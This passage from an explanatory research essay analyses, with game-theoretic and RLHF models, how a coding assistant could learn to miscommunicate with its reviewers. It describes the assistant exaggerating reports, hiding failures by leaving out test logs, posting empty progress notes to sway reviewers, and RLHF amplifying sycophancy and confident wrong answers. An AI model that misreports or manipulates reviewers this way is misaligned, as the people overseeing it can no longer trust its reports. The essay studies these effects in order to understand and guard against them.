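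The result differed in one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones. The receiver earned less than she would have by ignoring the messages, and the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that ties between the receiver's best actions are responsible, which would make the result an artefact of the coarse grid. It still deserves a follow-up, because the receiver did worse by listening even though she learned from her own payoffs.

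### When the reader always knows the current code

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let only the sender learn. In every round, the receiver knows the sender's current policy, including how often it experiments, and responds to each message with the average state in which the sender would send it. She is one of many readers, so she doesn't try to train the sender by punishing messages she dislikes. This receiver is an extreme case of a reader who adapts faster than the agent, but they prove that their theoretical results also hold for a receiver who has to learn, if she learns sufficiently faster than the sender.

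Their sender never completely stops experimenting, because the temperature falls only to a small positive value and the sender also picks a message at random with a small probability *ε*. This experimentation explains many of the results below.

Babbling can't survive when the sender and reader have no conflict of interest. Suppose there are 21 states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the sender chooses among 21 messages at random in every state. The reader responds to all of them with 0.5. If chance makes one message twice as likely in state 0.8 as in the others, the reader's best response to it rises to about 0.514. In state 0.8, the squared error from sending that message falls from 0.09 to 0.082, so the sender uses it more. In state 0.2, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.098, so the sender uses it less. Both changes raise the reader's response further, and the message gradually comes to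 mean "high". Any such accident starts this process, and a learner that experiments produces them constantly.

One might then expect the sender to reach a perfect code, which both sides would like best. But experimentation can undermine that as well. Suppose the sender reports every state truthfully, except that in 10% of rounds it picks a message at random. The reader can't tell which rounds those are, so she pulls every report a tenth of the way towards the overall average of 0.5. When she reads "0.2", she chooses

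0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23.

When the reader sees "0.15", she chooses 0.185. In state 0.2, the sender therefore gets her choice closer to the truth by reporting "0.15" instead of "0.2", and it learns to do that. Because "0.15" now often comes from state 0.2, the reader's response to it moves up. The sender then does better in state 0.15 by reporting "0.10", and the same shift repeats down to zero. Zero is the lowest possible message, so the lowest states end up sharing a message. The same thing happens at the top.

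On this grid, the sender never gains by exaggerating by one step if less than about 5% of its messages are random. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, the final rate was only 0.1%, far too low to make exaggeration worthwhile. The sender learned the shared messages early, while the temperature was high and its choices were close to random. Those messages were also an equilibrium at low rates of experimentation, so it often kept using them. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the sender nearly always found the perfect code.

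The mechanism needs only a cautious reader, whatever the reason for her caution. Reviewers who have seen an assistant make mistakes will probably discount its confident reports, and its gloomy ones too. An assistant that earns rewards purely for accurate reliance could then learn to overstate both. So exaggeration alone is poor evidence of a conflict of interest. The direction tells us more. In this model, exaggeration aimed at a cautious reader moves away from the average on both sides, whereas a sender that gains from being relied on too much exaggerates upwards. (Real readers may discount too much or too little, which changes the calculation.)

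Calvano and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much information gets through when interests are aligned. If learning settles, the final code must meet three conditions. First, states that share a message are next to each other. Second, the middle state has a message to itself, because the reader responds to a rarely used message with about 0.5, which is the right response for that state. Third, neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state, since otherwise the agent would do better to send the smaller group's message for the state at the edge of the larger group.

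With 21 states, the worst code that meets these conditions gives the middle state and its two neighbours a separate message each, then groups the remaining states on each side, moving outwards, into sets of two, three and four. The reader's expected loss is 0.0018 with this code and 0.0917 with no information, so she gets 98% of the possible benefit. This guaranteed share approaches 100% as the grid becomes finer.

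The simulations came out as the theorem predicts. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 from a babbling policy and 1,000 from a perfectly honest one.

| Starting policy | Lowest share of possible benefit | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Full honesty | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

No run in this set ended at 1, not even those that started there. A score of 0.98 makes the code look somewhat better than it is, because squared losses hardly penalise small errors. In the worst case, one message covers every state from 0.85 to 1. That width barely affects the score, but the message would be of little use to a reviewer who merges without reading at 0.95 and above.

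### When interests conflict and the code never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that when *b* is above a small threshold (0.025 for 21 states), the sender can't settle on any equilibrium. They also prove that if its policy settles, it must settle close to an equilibrium. So the policy keeps changing for as long as learning continues.

The two-interval equilibrium for *b* = 0.1 shows why. It needs only two messages, so most of the 21 go unused. In traditional game theory, the reviewer can interpret an unused message however she likes. If she reads it as "high", for example, the assistant gains nothing by sending it. But an assistant that experiments occasionally sends the unused messages, equally often in every state, so they carry no information and her best response is 0.5. For a patch at 0.4, the assistant wants her to choose 0.5, but the equilibrium report "high" leads her to choose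 0.65. The assistant therefore learns to send an unused message instead, and the equilibrium breaks down. It also breaks down if the assistant uses several messages interchangeably so that none goes unused, because a small difference in how often it sends them in two states grows, just as it does under babbling.

Calvano and colleagues ran simulations with *b* set to 0.1 and 0.2, and every run ended in a cycle. The sender grouped the highest states under one or more stable messages. Below a cutoff, it came close to giving each state its own message, but the assignments kept rotating. The sender gradually switched each state to a message that belonged to a higher one, because that brought the reader's response nearer to the sender's target. As the reader adjusted, the message became less useful, and the sender switched the higher states that had been using it to other messages. Eventually,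 the sender stopped using the lowest state's original message except in experiments. The reader then responded to that message with something close to 0.5, the sender began using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continued. Calvano and colleagues call this an "escalator".

Grade inflation is a rough parallel. The same mark means less each year, but an employer who knows what it meant in a given year can still learn from it. The reader in the model knows exactly what each signal means at any given time, so she loses almost nothing when the meanings keep changing. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, both sides did better on average than in the best static equilibrium.

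The paper shows the size of this gain in a chart but gives no figures in the text. In the two-interval equilibrium at *b* = 0.1, the reader's loss is 0.031 and the sender's is 0.041. With perfect information, these losses would be 0 and 0.01, so neither side could gain more than about 0.031 over that equilibrium. The exact benchmark differs slightly with 21 states.

This qualifies Garrido-Merchán's hard limit. The equilibrium analysis is right that no finer code can last as a fixed arrangement. But a sender that never settles on one code can use a series of fine-grained codes, and a reader who keeps up with the changes gets more than she would in any single equilibrium.

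Calvano and colleagues conclude that platforms using such algorithms are "naturally protected against extremely uninformative communication outcomes". That seems too strong, because the protection depends on the reader always knowing the current code. They conjecture that a reader who lags behind would be less protected, since the sender would be correcting for responses that had already changed. The cycles might then widen or collapse into babbling. They did not simulate a lagging reader, which may be the more realistic case for people reading a frequently updated assistant.

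Cooling the sender slowly leads it to the perfect code when interests are aligned, but lowers the sender's payoff when they conflict. A developer who doesn't know whether the assistant's reward conflicts with users' interests therefore can't choose a cooling schedule that is best in both cases.

### Why the two studies disagree

Condorelli and Furlan find that when the players' interests conflict, play settles at or slightly below the level of information the classical theory allows. Calvano and colleagues study almost the same game with different learners, and find that play never settles and that more information gets through.

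| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | 6 | 21 |
| Reader | a Q-learner with the same learning rate as the sender | knows the current policy and responds optimally |
| Experimentation | fades towards zero | a small amount always remains |
| Outcome with a conflict of interest | usually the best or second-best equilibrium | permanent cycles, with higher payoffs than the best equilibrium |

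The most likely explanation is what happens to unused messages. In Condorelli and Furlan's runs, once the sender stops trying a message, the receiver gets no more evidence about it and her response to it stops changing. If that response attracted the sender, the sender would still be using the message, so the unused messages are unattractive and the equilibrium holds. When Condorelli and Furlan supplied nine messages for six states, the sender learned to avoid the redundant messages, and the receiver's responses to them gave it no reason to return. In Calvano and colleagues' model, by contrast, every unused message gets a response near 0.5, which always suits some state better than the response to the message the sender uses in that state.

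The reader's speed probably matters too. Their reader reinterprets a message as soon as its use changes, so she can follow a rotating code. A reader who learns at the sender's pace would often act on an outdated code. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the explanation remains an inference. Adding permanent experimentation to Condorelli and Furlan's design would be a simple test of it.

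A deployed assistant could combine the features differently. A language model normally keeps some randomness in its outputs, so it doesn't stop experimenting completely. Its readers can't see its policy and have to learn from a limited number of cases. If they learn much faster than developers update the model, the cycling result is the better guide, and the meaning of stock phrases is likely to drift. If the two sides adapt at similar speeds, neither study covers the case well.

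### What small tables leave open about language models

A table with 21 states and 21 messages has 441 entries. In the runs without a conflict, Calvano and colleagues gave their sender 100 million rounds, or more than 200,000 per entry on average. A coding assistant rarely sees the same patch twice, so it has to generalise from one to another. When training makes it exaggerate about one patch, it will probably exaggerate about similar ones too. This could stop the escalator, which relies on states changing their messages separately, or it could make the whole vocabulary inflate at once. We can't find out which from a lookup table, because it learns each state's entries separately.

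The learners in these simulations also start with messages that mean nothing, whereas a language model starts with words its readers already understand. Calvano and colleagues examined this difference in two variations, one with a small penalty for departing from the natural label for a state and one in which some receivers took messages at face value. The same patterns recurred, and the sender learned the natural vocabulary. This is mildly encouraging for the use of plain language, but nobody has measured whether training a language model imposes a comparable penalty for using words in unusual ways.

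In the model, the state is a single number, and the size of the conflict, *b*, is the same in every state and known to the reader. A real report covers many things, such as whether the tests pass, whether the design is sound and whether anything else might break. An assistant's interests may match the reviewer's on some of these and not on others, so one value of *b* won't describe the whole report.

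The results in this section apply mainly to agents that developers update on current users' reactions, because the reward model in standard RLHF is frozen.

Condorelli and Furlan point out that people in laboratory versions of this game tend to convey more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, and that simple reinforcement learners fit those data poorly. They also ask whether language models, which they did not simulate, would transmit more information than their tabular learners or deceive people more easily. Calvano and colleagues plan experiments on whether people can notice and follow changes in an algorithm's signaling code.

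## What the agent learns when the reader misweighs evidence

The reader in Calvano and colleagues' model knew how informative each message was and weighed it correctly. A human reader may not know how often an assistant writes "ready to merge" about a broken patch, or she may know and still change her mind too little or too much. Persuasion with commitment is a useful starting point for studying the second error on its own, because the sender's rule for choosing messages is fixed and public, so nobody is mistaken about it. The standard theory of such games, as Kamenica (2019) describes it, covers only people who understand how the information is generated and respond to it rationally.

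### A sender that fixes its rule in advance

The best-known example of persuasion with commitment is in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report all the results. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, which is 60% of all defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

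The prosecutor's only constraint is that the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt, averaged over the possible findings, must equal her prior of 30%. She convicts if her belief is at least 50%. The prosecutor therefore gets the most convictions by producing a belief of exactly 50% in 60% of cases and 0% in the rest. Stronger evidence would raise her belief above 50%, but it would have to appear in fewer cases to keep the average at 30%, so she would convict less often.

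The patch example works the same way. The reviewer initially thinks a patch is 25% likely to be sound and merges at 60%, so the assistant can recommend at most 0.25/0.6 = 41.7% of patches. It recommends every sound patch and two-ninths of the unsound ones, so 60% of the recommended patches are sound. Two-ninths was also the rate of faked test results in the partly informative equilibrium, where the reviewer merged only half of the passing patches. With the rule fixed, she can merge all the recommended patches, so merges double from about 21%. She is no better off on average, because when 60% of the patches are sound, the 4 she gains on each sound one and the 6 she loses on each unsound one cancel out.

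Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver gives the sender more. So 41.7% is the maximum for any assistant whose reviewer understands its reports and updates correctly, whether or not the assistant commits to a reporting policy in advance.

### Readers who move too little or too far

Now suppose that the reviewer knows the rule but doesn't move all the way to the correct belief. Let μ₀ be her prior, ν the correct updated belief and *q* the belief at which she merges. With updating strength α, she ends up believing

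(1 − α)μ₀ + αν.

At α = 0 she ignores the message, and at α = 1 she updates correctly. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, apply this model to AI systems that advise people, such as an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Setting the reader's belief equal to *q* and solving for ν gives the weakest evidence that still persuades her:

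ν = μ₀ + (*q* − μ₀)/α.

For a reviewer with α = 0.7, this is 0.25 + 0.35/0.7 = 0.75. At least 75% of the patches the assistant recommends must therefore be sound, so it can recommend at most 0.25/0.75 = 33.3% of all patches. At α = 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47, only proof that a patch is sound can persuade her. Below that value, no single message can, because even proof leaves her belief that the patch is sound under 60%.

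Pan and colleagues consider values of α up to 1. With α above 1 and beliefs capped at 0 and 1, their formula roughly models a reader who overreacts. At α = 1.25, the correct belief only has to reach 53%, and the assistant recommends 47.2% of patches.

| Updating strength | Patches recommended and merged | Sound share of these | Reviewer's average gain per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.47 | 0% | none merged | 0 |
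| about 0.47 | 25% | 100% | +1 |
| 0.7 | 33.3% | 75% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 41.7% | 60% | 0 |
| 1.25 (extension) | 47.2% | 53% | −0.33 |

In this example, a reviewer who discounts evidence forces the assistant to send more informative messages, while one who overreacts encourages it to exaggerate. The reviewer who discounts evidence even does better than one who updates correctly, unless she discounts it so heavily that the assistant can't persuade her. But this only applies when the reviewer needs convincing. If she would merge anyway, the assistant benefits when she reacts weakly to bad news.

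Pan and colleagues prove that, for any α up to 1, persuasion never leaves the reader worse off on average than having no messages. This is because a discounted belief lies between the prior and the correct belief. If an action is no better than her default choice at the prior but at least as good at the discounted belief, it is also at least as good at the correct belief. The argument fails for an overreacting reader because the correct belief then lies between the prior and her own belief, and the last row of the table shows her ending up worse off.

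A deployed assistant usually has one policy for many readers. Suppose half of them update correctly and half are sceptics with α = 0.7. If 60% of the assistant's recommendations are sound, they persuade only the first half, and 20.8% of patches are merged on average. Raising the share to 75% persuades everyone and gets 33.3% merged. The stricter standard is better for the assistant as long as fewer than 80% of its readers update correctly, so the sceptics' presence gives the other readers more reliable recommendations. That benefit disappears if the assistant can tell from the conversation which kind of reader it has and adjust its standard.

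### Several messages instead of one

A coding assistant may post a report, then a test summary, then a reply to a comment. For a reader who updates correctly, it makes no difference whether the evidence arrives in one piece or in several. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) studies readers who underreact to each message, starting from the belief the last one left them with. Suppose a reviewer moves only 40% of the way to the correct belief (α = 0.4). Proof that a patch works raises her belief that it does from 25% to 55%, which is not enough for her to merge it. A second proof raises it to 73%, and she merges. Azrieli and Das show that when there are two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one, the sender can gain by sending a reader like this a sequence of messages.

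In that case the repetition helps the reviewer, because the patch works. But a reader who always underreacts also never rules anything out. After conclusive evidence that a patch is broken, a reviewer with α = 0.7 still gives it a 7.5% chance of working, and later messages can raise that estimate. An assistant that can keep sending messages may therefore regain some of the ability to exaggerate that her underreaction took away.

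How much timing matters depends on the form of the underreaction. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that for a broad class of updating rules, the sender is indifferent to timing if and only if the reader would reach the same belief by taking the signals together or one at a time. This is true of readers who shrink the strength of each piece of evidence by a fixed power, but not of readers who stop part of the way to the correct belief, as in the α model. Even if the two kinds of reader respond identically to one message, they can respond differently to a series of three.

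Kobayashi also considers readers who neglect base rates, giving too little weight to how common something is to begin with. One way to model them is to raise the prior odds to a power below 1. With a power of one-half, a reviewer who starts at odds of 1 to 3 that a patch is sound moves to 1 to 1.73 after a message that contains no information. Her belief that the patch is sound rises from 25% to 37%, and a second empty message takes it to 43%. Empty messages alone would never take it past 50%, but a much weaker recommendation could now persuade her. An assistant rewarded for merges could therefore learn to post progress notes that contain no information.

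### Learning a reader's updating strength from her decisions

So far, the assistant has known α. Pan and colleagues ask how a sender could learn α over a long series of cases by observing only the reader's actions. In their basic model, α never changes, and the sender knows the prior and both sides' payoffs. The sender publicly commits to a rule before each case. They measure the sender's performance by regret, the total reward it loses compared with a sender that knew α from the start, which for the coding assistant is the number of merges lost.

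The assistant can test a guess *m* at the reader's α by making its recommendations just strong enough to persuade a reader whose α is *m*. If she merges a recommended patch, her α is at least *m*, and if she refuses, it is lower. The assistant learns only from the patches it recommends, because she sends the others back whatever her α is.

An obvious method is binary search, which always tests the middle of the remaining range. For a reviewer with α = 0.7, the range starts as 0.47 to 1, so the first guess is 0.73, which makes the recommendations 73% sound. She refuses to merge. The next guess is 0.6, which makes them 83% sound, and she merges. She also merges at the third guess, 0.67, so α must lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

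The assistant loses far more merges by guessing too high than by guessing too low. While it tests 0.6, it gets 30% of patches merged instead of 33.3%, a loss of about 3 merges per 100 patches. While it tests 0.73, it gets none merged and loses about 33 per 100. Pan and colleagues compare this to a seller who posts a price without knowing what the buyer would pay. The seller loses only the difference if the price is slightly below the buyer's limit, but loses the whole sale if it is slightly above.

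Their alternative, safe exploration, approaches α from the cautious side. The assistant starts with the lowest guess and raises it in equal steps until the reader refuses. It then returns to the last guess she accepted and climbs again, with a step equal to the square of the previous one (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on). With the same reviewer, the first two climbs end in immediate refusals, at guesses of 0.97 and 0.72. On the third climb she accepts three guesses, the last of them 0.65, before refusing at 0.72 again. Each climb includes at most one refusal with a large loss, and the range shrinks so quickly that few climbs are needed.

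Over *T* cases, binary search has regret of order at most log *T*, while safe exploration has regret of order log log *T*. For a million patches, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and the logarithm of that is about 4.3. These figures show how the losses grow, but the number of lost merges also depends on the prior and the cutoff. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the log log *T* rate, and they extend safe exploration to any finite number of states and actions.

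A sender that learns the reader's α can leave her better or worse off. If an assistant wrongly assumes that a reviewer with α = 0.7 updates correctly, it makes recommendations that are 60% sound, and she refuses them all. An assistant that knew her α would have gained her 0.5 per patch. Pan and colleagues give an example in which the reader does better when the sender doesn't know her α. She can do nothing, take a moderate step or take a drastic one. The sender prefers the drastic step and thinks that evidence of 50% will persuade her to take it. Because her α is 1/3, she takes only the moderate step, for which 40% would have been enough, and earns 0.3. A sender that knew her α would have given her the weaker evidence, and she would have earned 0.25.

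Ordinary training exposes the agent to the same lopsided losses, even though it doesn't carry out either search. If the strength of an assistant's recommendations varies a little from case to case, it loses less by aiming somewhat above the cutoff than by aiming exactly at it. A trained assistant is therefore likely to be slightly more informative than the table suggests. This inference assumes that the reader has a sharp cutoff, but a real reviewer may accept a report at one time and refuse the same report at another. Pan and colleagues leave such noisy responses for future work.

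### Readers who bluff

A reader who notices that the assistant is learning from her decisions may start making them to influence what it learns. For example, a reviewer who updates correctly gains nothing on average from accepting recommendations when 60% of them are sound, so she can refuse them without losing anything. If her refusals lead the assistant to estimate her α at 0.7, it will raise its standard to 75%, and she will gain 0.5 per patch.

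*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) analyses this kind of bluffing, although the unknown in its model is the reader's prior belief rather than her α. In the paper's example, a company sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text processed. The company has an internal estimate of whether the model can handle a request, and always wants the customer to go ahead. The customer wants to pay only for requests that succeed. The company doesn't know how optimistic the customer is initially, and the customer may turn down a promising request today to get franker assessments later. Li and Lin's earlier paper, *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024), avoided this problem by assuming that receivers consider only the current case and know the true frequencies.

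Li and Lin's solution is to combine binary search with a delay. The sender records how the reader responds the first time a test signal comes up. It then keeps the same rule for *m* more rounds and ignores what she does in them. Let γ be the value she puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. The most she can gain from a bluff is

γ^(*m*+1)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this is 9 if there is no delay and less than 0.05 if the delay is 50 rounds. Payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, so with the longer delay a bluff is worth making only if it barely lowers her current payoff. This happens only when she is close to indifferent, and a false response then barely distorts the sender's estimate. After the search, the sender makes its messages slightly more convincing than the estimate requires, to allow for the remaining error. Its regret grows at most as the square of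 log *T*, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The method relies on the reader being less patient than the sender. Li and Lin prove that if the reader cares about the future as much as the present, no learning algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than *T*. This probably matters little for most coding assistants, because one reviewer among thousands has almost no influence on training. A large customer could have more influence if all its engineers followed the same review policy. Even then, a developer who retrains the assistant every few months unintentionally imposes a long delay before those reviews affect it.

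### Credulous readers and overlooked motives

Face-value receivers give the evidence its full weight but think it is stronger than it is. The economists Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani showed in *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (2007) that a mixture of credulous and sophisticated readers can lead to inflated language, in which the sender exaggerates whatever the true state is. Sophisticated readers correct for this, but credulous readers believe what they read.

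The squared-loss payoffs of Sobel and Crawford's model show where the inflation stops. The assistant wants readers to rely on a patch of soundness *x* by *x* + *b*, and it reports *x* + *k*. A share *n* of readers take the report literally, while the rest subtract *k* and arrive at *x*. The first group relies on the patch by *k* − *b* more than the assistant wants, and the second by *b* less. The assistant has no reason to change its report when these two errors balance:

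*n*(*k* − *b*) = (1 − *n*)*b*, which gives *k* = *b*/*n*.

With *b* = 0.1 and 30% of readers credulous, the assistant exaggerates by 0.33. Sophisticated readers lose nothing, but credulous readers overrely on every patch by 0.33, which is more than is optimal even for the assistant. If only 10% were credulous, the exaggeration would rise to 1, because only credulous readers' overreliance limits it. This calculation assumes a rating scale with no upper limit. On a scale that ends at 1, the assistant can't exaggerate past the top rating, so the best patches have to share it.

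The assistant in the patch example has no such restraint, because its reward never falls when a reader relies on it too much. It therefore matters a great deal whether a real system's reward ever falls in that case.

Readers can also overlook that the sender's choice of message depends on what it knows. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modelled this in *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005), named after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where bidders overlook what others' low bids reveal. A cursed reader knows how often each message appears overall, but gives weight χ to the possibility that messages are unrelated to the state. In a signalling game her belief is χμ₀ + (1 − χ)ν, the same as that of a reader with updating strength 1 − χ. Neglecting the sender's motives in this way therefore makes her respond too little to messages, unlike taking them at face value, which makes her gullible.

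Underreacting to evidence can also hurt a reviewer who merges by default. Suppose that 80% of patches are sound, and that an assistant attaches a test log if the tests pass and leaves it out if they fail. If the tests are reliable, a missing log means that the patch is broken. But a reviewer with α = 0.2 still gives the patch a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of working, and she merges it. Her weak reaction, which makes her impossible to persuade when sound patches are rare, here lets the assistant hide failures by omitting the log, and training that rewards merges would not discourage it from doing so.

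### How people weigh algorithmic advice

Laboratory research doesn't supply a single value of α. Azrieli and Das call underreaction to new information well documented, while Pan and colleagues cite experiments that found both underreaction and overreaction. They also cite an experiment in which Wei Tang and Chien-Ju Ho found that linear updating approximates people's behaviour in persuasion games reasonably well. This result supports the model's linear form more than any particular value of α.

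Studies differ on how readily people trust algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In most of their experiments, people moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, though experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. The two results are compatible if people trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust once they see it make mistakes.

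Explanations can cause overreliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI recommendations on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This may be the most relevant of these findings to code reports, which consist largely of explanation, although the experiment used text classification and test questions rather than code.

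To estimate α, an experimenter has to know how good the advice was. The standard measure in this research, the "weight of advice", is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and her original estimate. It can differ from α because moving all the way is often wrong. If she and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, she should move halfway. If she moves 40% of the way, she has covered 80% of the correct distance, so her α is 0.8 rather than 0.4.

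These experiments also predate today's language models, and much of the advice in them was a single number or label. It therefore seems safer to use a range of α values when making a forecast about a current assistant. In the patch example, raising α from 0.7 to 1.25 lowers the share of merged patches that are sound from 75% to 53%, and the evidence doesn't rule out either value.

### When a trained system is committed to a rule

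The persuasion results assume that the sender is bound by its rule and that the reader knows the rule. A trained model meets the first condition between updates, because its policy is fixed and it can't switch to another one in cases where that would get a better result.

However, training may never find the rule that a committed sender would choose. If training rewards each report only for whether its own patch is merged, recommending one more unsound patch increases the assistant's reward as long as the reviewer follows its recommendations. The merges lost once she notices don't count against that report. To reach the 41.7% rule, developers would have to compare whole policies and score each one only after reviewers had adjusted to it.

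Readers often don't know how reliable an agent's recommendations are. A reviewer needs to see how about 200 merged patches turn out before she can tell, with reasonable confidence, recommendations that are 60% sound from ones that are 53% sound. If the developers update the model before then, her knowledge is out of date. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings in which a sender can realistically commit to a fixed way of signaling, including schools with a set grading policy and drug trials that researchers must design and register in advance. A developer would come close to this kind of commitment by publishing how often each type of recommendation proved correct and keeping the model unchanged while those figures were in use.

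Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues its official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the reader can't tell which has happened. If the bank always issues the official report, the model is the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's. Suppose the coding assistant likewise ignores its published rule in 10% of cases and recommends merging regardless of the patch's quality. It then has to follow a stricter rule in the other cases, recommending about 14% of unsound patches instead of 22%, and total merges stay at 41.7%. If it ignores the rule in more than two-ninths of cases, fewer than 60% of the patches it recommends are sound even if it is completely honest in the rest, and a reviewer who updates correctly merges none of them.

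## What the agent learns when a biased judge trains it

In the persuasion models, a reviewer could turn down a recommendation that was too weak, and the assistant had to allow for that. In standard RLHF, a frozen reward model scores the outputs instead. If the people whose ratings trained it consistently overrated some kind of output, the error stays in the reward for the whole training run. The error's effect depends on its size, on how common that kind of output was before training, and on how far the policy is allowed to drift from the starting model.

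### The optimum of regularised RLHF

Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives output *y* to a certain prompt, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward model's score. Regularised RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β is the price of moving. A small β therefore means strong optimisation. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

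At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total. This requires *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) to have the same value for every output, and solving for π gives

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two outputs, *Z* cancels. The odds of one against the other are their starting odds multiplied by exp(difference in score/β).

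Suppose a user asks a coding assistant why a program crashes. The starting model gives a correct, plainly worded answer 80% of the time and a wrong but confident one 20% of the time. Raters score the correct answer 0.6 and the wrong one 0.7. The odds of the wrong answer start at 0.25. Training with β = 0.2 multiplies them by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises the wrong answer's share to 29%. With β = 0.05, the factor is e^2, or about 7.4, and the share reaches 65%. At this lower β, the average score rises only from 0.62 to 0.665, while the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 35%.

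If the raters had checked the wrong answer and given it 0.5, the same training would have nearly eliminated it.

| β | Wrong answer's share if raters give it 0.7 | Share if they give it 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.2% |

The two columns differ by a rating error of 0.2. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) points out that an error of *c* in favour of some attribute multiplies the odds of an output that has it by e^(*c*/β). With *c* = 0.2 and β = 0.05, that is a factor of about 55. The formula also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct-alignment method. It describes the end point of ideal training, and real runs may stop well short of that, so it predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

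### Consistent errors and random ones

Raters also make random mistakes. Suppose these are independent, typically 0.3 in size, and too high as often as too low. The average of 1,000 ratings of confident answers is then off by only about 0.01. But if every rater also overrates confident answers by 0.2, the average is about 0.2 too high however many ratings the developers collect.

When raters choose between two answers, random errors shrink the difference in score rather than cancelling out. Suppose raters would normally pick the better answer 90% of the time, but choose at random in a fifth of cases. They then pick the better answer 82% of the time, and the reward model scores it about 1.5 points higher than the other answer, instead of 2.2. Training still favors the better answer, but less strongly, as if β were 45% larger.

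Some random error remains because a language model can produce far more outputs than anyone could rate. The reward model has to extrapolate, so some of its scores will be too high by chance, and the optimal policy gives those outputs extra weight. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s* across outputs of equal quality, the trained policy's average output scores *s*²/β too high. When *s* and β are both 0.05, the average score is 0.05 too high. Such errors can waste a good deal of optimisation, but unlike consistent errors, they don't let anyone predict what the outputs will look like.

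Some disagreement between raters is systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for distortions that arise when a rater's state changes. These errors are correlated, so collecting more ratings under the same conditions may not remove them.

Ferrara and colleagues used 60 simulated annotators to compare the effects of shared and individual errors. They signed every answer in a public dataset with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and gave the annotators a known average preference for certain names. The starting model signed with women's names about half the time. After DPO, it did so 96% of the time. On race, a third of the annotators leaned the opposite way from the rest, and the trained model still used the majority's favoured names 99% of the time. The policy could learn the annotators' shared preference but not their individual deviations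 from it, because its input never identifies who will judge its output.

### When training makes a bad output more common

A biased reward doesn't always change behaviour much. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show when it increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that, at the optimum, sycophantic answers become more common exactly when their average value of exp(*r*/β) is higher than that of answers that correct the user. The proof also covers any other yes-or-no property of an output.

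With weak optimisation, this condition reduces to a comparison of average scores. With strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, and the result can reverse. Suppose correct answers to the crash question all score 0.6. Of the wrong answers, 95% are clumsy and score 0.5, while 5% are persuasive and score 0.8. Wrong answers score less on average, and mild optimisation (β = 0.2) reduces their share from 20% to 15%. Stronger optimisation (β = 0.05) raises it to 42%, and nearly all of those wrong answers are persuasive. A developer who saw accuracy improve under mild optimisation would be wrong to expect the same from the full run.

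The result also depends on how often the starting model gives the confident wrong answer. If it did so only 0.1% of the time, training with the original scores of 0.6 and 0.7 at β = 0.05 would raise that to just 0.7%. RLHF of this kind reweights what the model already produces, so a rating error does the most damage on questions where the model is unsure.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the bias back to the ratings. It depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, which can differ from what most of them prefer. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is obvious. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, and the reward model will on average score correction higher. This assumes that the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly.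 When it can't, the bias has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the misfit.

### Which surface features raters over-reward

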